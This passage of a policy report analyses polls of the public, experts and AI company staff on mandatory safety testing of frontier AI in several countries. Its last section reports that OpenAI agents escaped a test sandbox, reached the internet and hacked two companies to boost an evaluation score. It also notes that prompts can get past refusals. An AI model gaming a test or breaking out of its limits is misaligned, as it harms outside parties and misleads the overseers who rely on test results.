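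None of the American surveys described here asked respondents whether companies already have to test their models. Some people who say the government has done about the right amount may think testing is already required. Others may support a testing bill because they think companies do no testing. A pollster could correct both mistakes for a random half of respondents and see whether support changed.

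People know little about the rules, but their answers vary with what they expect from AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative thought the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Random answers would not produce this pattern, but a general feeling about AI could, and someone with that feeling might support almost any restriction a pollster proposed.

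### Support after hearing the arguments

Most respondents in the University of Maryland surveys still favoured testing after weighing arguments for and against it, so their support was probably not a pure guess.

The researchers did not interview the respondents again weeks later. Their result is good evidence of what people conclude after thinking about testing for a few minutes, but weaker evidence that they already held that opinion or kept it. Zaller and Feldman's theory fits both this result and the opposition to SB 1047 in the poll that described the bill most negatively, because a balanced briefing brings to mind reasons on both sides, while a hostile description brings to mind mostly reasons to oppose the bill.

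### A general view about risky products

The best reply to a sceptic is that people who know nothing about AI evaluations can still firmly believe that someone should check risky products before companies sell them. Few people could explain how engineers certify an aircraft, but their wish for certified aircraft is still a real opinion. Respondents may be applying an opinion they already hold about risky products to AI.

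*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. In a large survey of American adults, concern about AI was related to whether people favoured unrestricted innovation or the precautionary principle, which holds that society should guard against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. Concern was also related to trust in science, experience with tools such as ChatGPT, and gender. But concern about AI is not the same as support for testing, and a correlation does not show that the general belief came first.

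When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about formal safety review, it told them that supporters wanted checks on AI "just like other products that could affect public safety". Among voters who took a side, 77% were in favour. The next question offered a choice between voluntary and required review without mentioning other products, and 75% of those who took a side chose required review. The similar results are weak evidence that support doesn't depend on the comparison with other products, because voters may have remembered it from the previous question or made it on their own.

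A view about products could matter politically even if people rarely think about AI. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) revised his earlier work to give more weight to opinions that politicians cannot easily shape. These include latent opinions, which may not appear in polls until events prompt people to express them. His example is President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls did not show such strong feeling. Voters who are only mildly interested in AI testing today might become angry if an untested model caused a disaster.

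The same theory suggests that people who firmly believe in checking products may not firmly support every law that claims to do so. Many people also have a general view that government is slow and that officials have too much power, and most respondents in the Maryland survey found that objection to testing convincing. Respondents usually favor safety when a pollster raises both concerns, but they might not after a long campaign about bureaucrats and delayed medicines.

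A pollster could test the product-safety explanation with a single survey. Half of the sample, chosen at random, would say whether companies should have to test powerful AI models before release, and the other half would answer the same question about an unfamiliar food additive. If support were about equal, the polls on AI would mostly be measuring a general belief about new products. Much higher support for testing AI would suggest that people think something about AI itself calls for tests. The pollster could ask the same people the same question a few months later to check whether their answers last.

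If the explanation is right, it supports a legal duty to test. It also gives some support to stopping the sale of models that fail, because few people would see much point in testing a product that the company could sell whatever the result. But it does not show that people want the government to license models that pass.

A general view about products also can't settle how a testing law should work. It gives no basis for choosing between SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs and one of $10 million, or for deciding how much help with a biological weapon should count as a failure. Someone may want "independent" tests without having considered whether the company or a regulator should choose the auditor. On harder questions, many people say they don't know, as about a third of Verasight's respondents did when asked who should settle safety disputes.

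## Public opinion in the United Kingdom, the European Union and other countries

Polls in rich countries outside the United States also find majorities for AI testing, though few use the same questions as American polls. This would be expected if Americans support testing because they think someone should check risky products, since people in other countries also want safe aircraft and medicines. People in China and India seem less inclined to put safety ahead of innovation.

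### A seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment on 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between invented proposals that differ in several features, which a computer sets at random. If people pick proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature must be the reason, because the proposals' other features even out over thousands of choices.

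The proposals in this experiment, fielded in December 2025, varied in whether they aimed to make people safer from AI harms or to strengthen AI innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents read a short, balanced account of AI's benefits and risks and then judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

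People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also preferred government over firms and international over national rules, by about 3 points each.

The 12-point gap understates how often safety won when the two purposes met head to head. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so it could not affect the choice, and the whole gap came from the other 57%. If p is the share of those pairs in which people picked the safety proposal, then

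0.57 × (2p − 1) = 0.12, so p ≈ 0.605

Respondents therefore preferred safety about three times in five. The same calculation gives about 53% for government over firms.

In American polls, about four in five of those who take a side choose safety over speed or innovation. The experiment was likely to find a smaller majority because a proposal's other two features could outweigh its purpose. The innovation proposals were also a form of regulation, so respondents never had to choose between safety and no rules. Careless answering is a less likely explanation, because the results were only slightly stronger after excluding the roughly 39% of respondents who failed a demanding attention check.

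The national results are not equally reliable. The survey company, Dynata, used opt-in panels that included few people with little education in India, South Africa and the UK, and it gave some of these respondents more than 16 times the average weight. When weights average 1, the design effect is 1 plus the square of their standard deviation. For India, this is 1 + 2.39², or about 6.7, so the 2,060 interviews are about as precise as 310 from a simple random sample.

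| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1 to 7) | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred author of the rules | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | about 440 |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | about 1,960 |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | about 1,910 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Moderate | Technology firms, slightly | about 1,180 |
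| South Africa | 5.07 | Moderate | No clear preference | about 310 |
| India | 4.77 | Weak | No clear preference | about 310 |
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically significant | Government | about 1,930 |

The Chinese result had a p-value of 0.072. If people in China had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The weights in China were nearly even, so the weak result reflects a small preference rather than a small effective sample. The Indian result is less clear. Lundgren and Tallberg describe a modest preference for safety there in their main text, but report in their supplement that it fell just short of significance. Without the weights, the results in both countries are significant at the 5% level.

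China also had the highest agreement that AI needs regulation, so people can support regulation without wanting it to put safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about technology-driven growth. This fits the finding in *What Does the Public Think About AI*, a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), that people in these two countries are often more positive about AI than Americans and Britons.

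Managers and professionals with high incomes and high levels of education had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety and an 8.6-point stronger preference for government authority than people with none of these advantages. Left–right ideology made little difference to any of the three preferences.

The experiment covered uses of AI at work, by the police and by armies. It did not mention frontier models or tests, so its results do not measure support for a testing mandate. The choice between government and firms concerned who would write the rules. A Brazilian who preferred rules written by companies might still have wanted outsiders to check that the companies obeyed them.

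### Testing questions in nine countries

The British government had asked about testing directly two years earlier. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports a poll that Deltapoll ran online on 9–13 October 2023, ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit. It covered 10,163 adults, about 1,100 in each of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

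Majorities in all nine countries agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe, from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. Majorities also supported having a government-backed AI safety institute evaluate powerful AI, from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy.

This is the fairest comparison between Americans and other publics on testing, because everyone answered the same questions in the same week. No country, including the United States, exceeded the UK's 76% support for expert testing. But neither question mentioned a legal duty, so someone who agreed that experts should test powerful AI might be satisfied with voluntary agreements between companies and governments.

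In the UK, 76% agreed with testing by independent experts, while 62% supported testing by the government-backed institute. Gallup later found that independent testing also had more support than government testing in the United States. Some people in both countries seem to want tests but hesitate when the government runs them.

Support for testing did not depend on pessimism about AI. In Singapore, people who thought AI had more benefits than risks outnumbered those who thought the opposite, yet support for expert testing was as high as in the UK, where pessimists outnumbered optimists. The Japanese leaned towards pessimism but were the least supportive of testing. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States view AI more negatively than people in five Western European countries.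 Singapore's results suggest that the more optimistic Europeans do not necessarily want less testing.

Differences in how people use survey scales may explain some of Japan's low figures. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents in their experiment rated every proposal higher than respondents elsewhere did, and attributed this to answering habits rather than opinion. A habit of avoiding agreement would similarly lower both of Japan's figures.

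### British support for testing and licensing

In January 2025, 87% of British adults said they would back a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems safe before release, according to TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*. YouGov interviewed 2,344 adults online on 16–17 January for ControlAI, a non-profit with an interest in high figures. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and has drafted a bill to prevent its development, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

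ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports levels of support for a range of measures, but not the exact questions or the share opposed. The AI Safety Institute in the table, now called the AI Security Institute, is the British government body that tests AI models.

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove systems safe before release | 87% |
| AI Safety Institute must test advanced models | 82% |
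| Companies are legally accountable for harm from AI | 82% |
| Government monitors large clusters of computing power | 76% |
| AI Safety Institute becomes a regulator | 74% |
| Developers need a licence | 71% |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

The American polls leave open whether people who want compulsory testing would also accept pre-release approval, and the British result on licences offers some evidence. If all respondents answered both questions, at least 53% of British adults (82 + 71 − 100) supported both compulsory testing and licensing, or about two thirds of those who supported testing. At least 11% supported testing but not licensing. Licensing was less popular than testing, but a large majority still supported it. Whether that majority would support pre-release approval depends on what respondents thought a licence involved. Some may have pictured a permit for the company,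 much as a driving licence certifies the driver, rather than a separate approval for each model.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that promotes social benefits from data and AI, surveyed 1,928 British adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 82% wanted mandatory safety testing, the same share as in ControlAI's earlier poll. Parker works for the institute and used the results to argue that AI should be "safe before sale". The institute's poll concerned AI in general, while ControlAI's question was about advanced models, so the matching figures don't show that opinion stayed the same between the two.

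The institute also found that 89% of its respondents agreed that AI products should not reach the public until they were proven safe, "even if this slows things down". Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules. Both questions asked people to agree with a statement, so people's tendency to agree with statements cannot explain the 51-point difference.

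British people also favour testing for harms that have little to do with frontier risks. In a poll for the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse material, four in five adults wanted the government to require tests for AI-related harms before products are released (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*).

The main British evidence of public caution about regulation comes from ITIF, a sponsor that is sceptical of regulation. In its *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), 56% thought that policymakers should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. But 70% wanted to hold AI companies legally accountable for negative outcomes, so at least 26% supported both caution in general and this particular rule. People who want careful lawmaking may likewise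 support a careful law on testing.

### Regulators and the power to stop a product

The best British sample comes from an earlier survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It covered 3,513 people from a probability panel in late 2024, according to *How does public feel about artificial intelligence*, a summary by the British research organisation NatCen.

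The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) found that 88% of respondents considered it important that the government or regulators, not just private companies, could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In the institute's 2025 poll, 89% supported a power to halt the use and distribution of AI that had caused harm. Both questions concern products already in use, so the results are good evidence of support for recalls but weaker evidence of support for holding back a model that nobody has used yet.

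People were less united on who should be responsible. In the 2024 survey, 58% said an independent regulator should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, and 58% said the companies developing it should be, so at least 16% named both. People under 45 leaned towards the companies and those over 55 towards a regulator, which resembles the age pattern in some American polls. As with similar American answers, people who named the companies may still want an outside inspector.

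*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,911 British adults by the research group Diffusion. The survey had philanthropic funding, and YouGov collected the data. One question asked respondents to choose between two approaches to AI safety. The first gave the government powers "to investigate, audit, and, if necessary, halt risky AI systems" built by major technology firms. The second trusted leading companies to manage safety voluntarily, so that bureaucracy would not slow innovation. Respondents chose government powers by 78% to 10%, with 11% unsure.

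The option combined three powers, so support for it doesn't show how many people wanted audits alone. It also described the systems as "risky", which makes the power to halt them easier to accept. But the alternative summarized the industry's case fairly, and only one in ten respondents chose it.

In the same survey, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. At least 58% of adults (78 + 80 − 100) both wanted the government to have these powers and doubted that it could control AI. Many Americans hold the same two views.

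Between two Ada Lovelace Institute surveys, the share of the British public who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72% (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). This is good evidence that more people came to see laws as reassuring. Stone's report describes both figures as support for regulation, then adds Diffusion's finding that 85% wanted strong laws and the institute's finding that 89% favoured safety over speed. He goes too far in treating the four figures as a steady rise in demand for regulation, because the last two polls asked different questions and don't show a trend.

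### Comparing Britain with the United States

Support for oversight looks higher in Britain than in the United States on most of the pairs of similar poll questions, but their wording differs enough to account for much of the gap.

| Subject | Britain | United States | Main difference in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent experts | 76% (2023) | 72% (2025) | Americans could name several kinds of tester; Britons agreed or disagreed with one |
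| Proof of safety before release | 87% (January 2025) | 76% (October 2025) | The American poll offered "unsure", which 12% chose |
| Safety even if it slows AI down | 89% (late 2025) | 86% (September 2026) | Proof of safety in Britain, independent standards in the United States |
| Government powers over voluntary safety | 78%–10% (December 2025) | 65%–22% (June 2026) | The government would still test models under the American voluntary option |
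| Putting the state's testing office into law | 74% (January 2025) | 64% (June 2026) | The British office would become a regulator; Americans also heard critics' arguments |

The fourth row has the widest gap. Among people who took a side, 89% of Britons and 75% of Americans chose the stricter option. But the voluntary option offered to Americans was government testing that companies could decline, while the one offered to Britons left safety to the companies themselves. The British option was therefore less attractive to anyone who wanted an outside check.

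Where the wording was identical, the two publics were much closer. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, average agreement that AI needs regulation was 5.54 in the UK and 5.40 in the United States. With the effective samples above, the margin of error on that 0.14-point difference is

1.96 × √(1.47² ÷ 444 + 1.59² ÷ 1,911) ≈ 0.15

The difference could therefore be due to chance. Adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and perceptions of AI risk increased it to about 0.29 points, which is more than chance would explain but still small on a seven-point scale.

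If the British are somewhat keener on strict rules, one reason could be that the rules would mostly affect foreign companies. In Diffusion's survey, people who thought relying on American technology made the UK too dependent outnumbered those who thought it kept the country at the cutting edge by 53 percentage points. Britons have less reason than Americans to worry that a testing mandate would slow down a national industry, although British users would also wait longer for new models.

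### The European Union

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to conduct evaluations that include adversarial testing, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft. Developers may do the testing themselves and do not need a regulator's approval before release. The Act is therefore closer to a testing mandate than to the licensing that 71% of Britons supported.

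Support for mandatory testing can mean different things depending on whether a law already exists. An American who says that the law should require testing is asking for a new requirement, but a German who says so may be endorsing the AI Act, asking for stricter rules or unaware that the Act exists. None of the European surveys described here separated these three groups or asked about the Act's requirements for the largest models.

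Deltapoll's 2023 survey remains the best evidence of opinion on testing itself. At least 59% of people in France, Germany and Italy agreed with testing by independent experts, and Italy had the highest support for a government-backed institute. The EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, so respondents could not have been defending a law already in force. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Preliminary survey results* (2023) also described broad and growing agreement in Europe and the United States that AI needs careful management, which could mean almost anything from voluntary guidelines to a ban.

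TÜV-Verband's *Große Mehrheit fordert gesetzliche Vorgaben für sichere KI* reports another German poll from before the Act's adoption, in which 83% favoured regulating AI. TÜV-Verband is the trade association for Germany's technical inspection companies, whose business is testing products. In its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* (2025), the association seeks legal and planning certainty for independent third-party testing. It therefore represents potential auditors, unlike the American sponsors discussed earlier, which were mostly campaigners or technology groups. The poll result is about regulation in general, so it doesn't show how many Germans want outside testing or whom they would trust to do it.

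Trust in the EU to regulate AI varies considerably among its members. Pew Research Center found that a median of 54% across nine member countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively. Germans and the Dutch were the most trusting, while the French, Greeks, Italians and Poles were the least. Italians had been the most supportive of a government-backed testing institute in 2023, so they may object less to public testing than to the EU running it, though the surveys differ in date and wording. European pollsters should still specify whether the tester would be a national or an EU body.

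Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Many people abroad might therefore not trust an international testing scheme led by the United States or China, even if they support testing.

### Australia, Canada and the global study

Deltapoll's survey included Canada, so at least 59% of Canadians agreed with expert testing in 2023 and at least 51% supported testing by a government-backed institute. The survey did not cover Australia, where the main evidence is broader. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that half of Australians use AI regularly and 65% expect it to bring a range of benefits, but their trust in it is low. It concludes that Australians need stronger safeguards before they will fully embrace the technology. Those safeguards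 could mean a testing mandate, but also privacy rules or better training at work.

The Australian figures come from the largest international survey on AI, which the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting firm KPMG. The survey began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that only 43% of respondents thought current regulation was adequate, and its summary describes this as a public mandate for national and international regulation.

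The figure doesn't measure opinion on testing, because a person may find the rules on deepfakes or personal data inadequate and have no view on evaluating frontier models. It is also a poor basis for ranking countries, since people in each are judging different laws. A German who calls the rules inadequate may want stricter enforcement of the AI Act, while an Australian who gives the same answer may want Australia to pass its first such law.

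## What AI experts and AI company staff think of required testing

Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of AI researchers whether the law should require safety tests. Surveys of specialists cover related questions, such as what companies should do and whether regulation will be too weak. Specialists mostly agree with the public on these questions, although they are much more optimistic about AI.

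Academics, AI company employees and chief executives have different stakes in a testing law. An academic loses little if one passes. An employee may see a product delayed, and a chief executive has to pay for the tests but may gain if a smaller competitor can't afford them.

### The 2023 survey of safety specialists

In April and May 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford asked specialists about 50 practices that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might adopt. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports that 98% agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it, and 98% agreed that third parties should audit the models.

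The researchers invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits, and 51 (55.4%) replied. The 98% who agreed were 50 of those 51. If all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed, 54% of those invited would still have agreed. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger limitation than the response rate, because Schuett and colleagues picked people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance. The result is therefore a poor guide to the views of the many AI researchers who work on something else.

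These specialists agreed with almost everything, and only 4.5% of their 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement, so the order of the items is more informative than the percentages. On a scale from −2 to 2, risk assessment before deployment averaged 1.9 and third-party audits 1.8. Notifying a government body before deployment averaged 0.9, one of the five lowest scores. Notification is a much milder demand than pre-release approval, so the same people might have supported licensing even less, unless they disliked notification because it would achieve too little. In Verasight's 2026 poll, by contrast, the public supported giving the government power to block risky models nearly as much as independent review.

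Someone can also think that a company should hire an auditor without wanting a law to require it. This may partly explain why company employees agreed with the statements more (1.54 on average) than people from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). The researchers had taken some of the statements from what the companies already did or planned to do, so employees could agree with those without committing to much.

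### AI researchers and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers that experts and the public gave to the same Pew Research Center questions in 2024. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its probability panel and 1,013 experts, all people in the United States who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Pew didn't weight the experts' answers because there are no reliable figures on the makeup of the whole AI expert population.

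| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Worry more that US regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
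| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts were four times as likely as the public to be excited about AI, but about equally likely to worry that regulation would be too weak. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same report, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that 21% of experts and 16% of adults were unsure about regulation. Among those who took a side, about 70% of each group thought regulation would fall short.

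This is useful evidence against the idea that people want AI regulated only because they don't understand it. It is weaker evidence of support for required testing, because an expert who wants more regulation may be thinking of privacy or bias. The survey also predates Trump's return to office and the incidents of 2026.

Among the experts Pew surveyed, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private businesses. The two groups held similar views of the government's ability to regulate. The gap may well reflect people's greater trust in firms like their own, but Pew's category covers any private business, so it may include few experts who have worked for a frontier developer.

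*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a much larger survey, suggests that most researchers worry mainly about things that frontier testing doesn't cover. It drew on answers from 4,260 researchers in 92 countries who had published AI papers, collected in June and July 2024. Asked for their single biggest worry, 11% described malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. Only 4% named alignment and control, and 3% existential risk.

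At most 18% of the answers were about malicious use, control or existential risk, the concerns most relevant to laboratory tests of whether a model could help with weapons or lead to a loss of human control. But a researcher who worries most about misinformation may still want someone to check whether a model can help build a bioweapon. The response rate was only 7.6%, and the survey took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment.

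Researchers and the British public chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But only 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that the public and AI researchers disagree about regulation, though it covers AI that might have experiences of its own, not AI with dangerous abilities. On a scale where positive numbers mean agreement, the public agreed that governments should pass regulation now (an average of 0.81), while AI researchers averaged −0.09. Researchers did agree that developers should adopt safeguards now (0.79).

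The researchers were split on regulating now, with at least a quarter agreeing and at least a quarter disagreeing. On average, they did not favor regulating once such systems existed or were close (−0.10), and they firmly rejected never regulating (−1.17). If researchers think about dangerous abilities in the same way, they would support testing more readily than a testing mandate. They may not, because bioweapons are a more familiar reason for government action than a machine's feelings.

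### Local and national officials

Elected officials have some experience putting rules into practice, though seldom for AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. When given a list of possible policies, 72% backed regulation to ensure that deployed AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair".

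That wording covers systems already in use and combines three aims, so an official who cared only about fairness could have said yes. It also doesn't specify whether anyone would test the systems. A narrower policy in the same list, auditing AI hiring systems for bias, had 52% support.

The survey is more informative about change, because the researchers repeated their questions. The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The overall 18-point rise is about three times what sampling error would plausibly produce with samples this size.

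Of the local officials, 52% said they would feel inadequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their jobs, while 30% said they would feel adequately informed. Officials who want safe AI systems but don't feel able to judge them have good reason to want someone else to do the testing.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports on a 2026 survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). In the survey, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level at which they would reconsider pushing for American leadership in AI. The survey closed before the loss-of-control incidents of 2026. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were not typical of government staff. A high estimate of risk also doesn't show which remedy they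 preferred.

### Company employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They were most concerned about automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

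SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By 2 August, Willison (2026) was citing 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

A signature count can't show what share of staff agree, partly because we don't know how many people could have signed. The 1,324 signatures would be 26% of a pool of 5,000 people but under 3% of a pool of 50,000. The share would be far smaller if the pool included everyone at Google and Meta than if it included only researchers.

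An open letter records only support, so even with the right denominator it can't show how many employees disagreed. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter or preferred to keep their names off it. Some who signed may have felt pressure to. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and Amodei's signature made it easy for Anthropic's staff to add theirs. Signing was riskier in 2024, when employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google signed a letter backing SB 1047 (Improve the News, *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*), because all three companies had criticised the bill.

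The 2026 letter is good evidence that over a thousand people in the AI industry, some of them very senior, wanted governments to be able to slow the industry down. Its request didn't cover required testing, so it isn't evidence of their views on that. An engineer could want governments to have the power to slow AI in an emergency and still think that routine government tests would waste time.

News reports have the same weakness as the letter. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. "Many" could mean fifty people or a majority. An anonymous survey using a known list of staff could show which, but the companies would have to run it or let someone else do so.

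The closest thing to a poll of AI company employees is the AI Policy Institute's July 2024 survey of Californians, in which tech workers supported SB 1047 by 64% to 17% and other voters supported it by 58% to 20% (AIPI, 2024). When asked specifically about requiring companies to test large models for catastrophic abilities, 70% of tech workers and 73% of all voters were in favour. Tech workers were less likely to support making developers liable for catastrophic harm (60% against 70%).

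The excerpted percentages for tech workers and everyone else average out to the overall figures if roughly 200 of the 1,000 respondents worked in tech. The poll's reported margin of 5.2 points implies a design effect of about 2.8, so the margin on the 64% is

1.96 × √(2.8 × 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 200) ≈ 11 points

Tech workers were therefore not measurably more supportive of the bill than their neighbours. The sample of 200 probably included very few people from frontier developers, if any, because tech workers also include people who maintain a hospital's computers or sell accounting software. The subgroup does show that familiarity with software doesn't turn most people against testing.

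### Company leaders

Anthropic has called for effective third-party testing of frontier systems since at least March 2024, when it published *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Trump's executive order should go further and make tests mandatory for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

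*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Amodei's essay that day proposed embedding evaluators in each company. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, rejects a general pause but proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and control of the industry's overall pace.

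The testing element of Amodei's proposal is stricter than the bill in AIPI's June poll. Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies, or third parties they license, would test every frontier model, and the government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. It could also block training and internal use, whereas the main polls on testing asked about models before release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

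Other leaders were less specific about outside testing. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said companies should prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen. OpenAI had given more detail in a June blueprint, where it proposed making a stronger CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the blueprint presents its duties as a list, even though some depend on others being in place first.

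David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. His argument is that fixed costs are harder on small companies. If the required tests cost $10 million per model, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it to test one model, but a startup with $50 million would spend 20%. The startup might give up, leaving the large company with less competition.

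A revenue threshold would address much of this. Amodei has pointed to SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, whose provisions depend on a company having at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. With that threshold, the same $10 million test could cost a covered company at most 2% of its revenue. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden. A large customer might, for instance, demand the same tests from an exempt supplier.

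Exemptions also carry safety risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. A high threshold protects competition but leaves more of these models untested. Sacks's objection is therefore strongest against a law that covers small custom models and weak against one limited to the few frontier companies.

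In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a different concern in September, that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could benefit whoever is ahead. However, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, which is a sacrifice for a company with close rivals. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution. Verasight found that the public is also suspicious of the industry's proposals. But a self-interested proposal can still be good, and licensed outside testers would reduce how much anyone had to trust Amodei's motives.

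### What tests can detect and who can run them

Specialists and the public both want someone to check frontier models. Specialists argue more than the public does about whether the checks would work, and much of that argument is about how much access testers would have.

An evaluator with "black-box" access can only send a model requests and read its answers, as a customer would. If the model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. The difference matters because a clever prompt may get past a refusal, and a thief who copied the model could train the refusal away. To learn whether the model has the knowledge, the evaluator may need a version without the safeguards or a view of the model's internal workings.

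Developers decide who gets such access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research finding that black-box access is insufficient for many rigorous audits, that auditors lack shared standards and tools, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Without shared standards, two honest auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite verdicts. A law that required an audit without specifying the auditor's access could produce a certificate that means very little. The employee-like access in Amodei's proposal is one way to address this problem.

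Testing itself can also be dangerous. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The test was useful in that OpenAI learned its agents could break into real systems. But a score obtained by cheating would have misled anyone who relied on it, and outsiders had already been harmed. Most polls ask about tests "before release", which would have been too late to protect those two companies.

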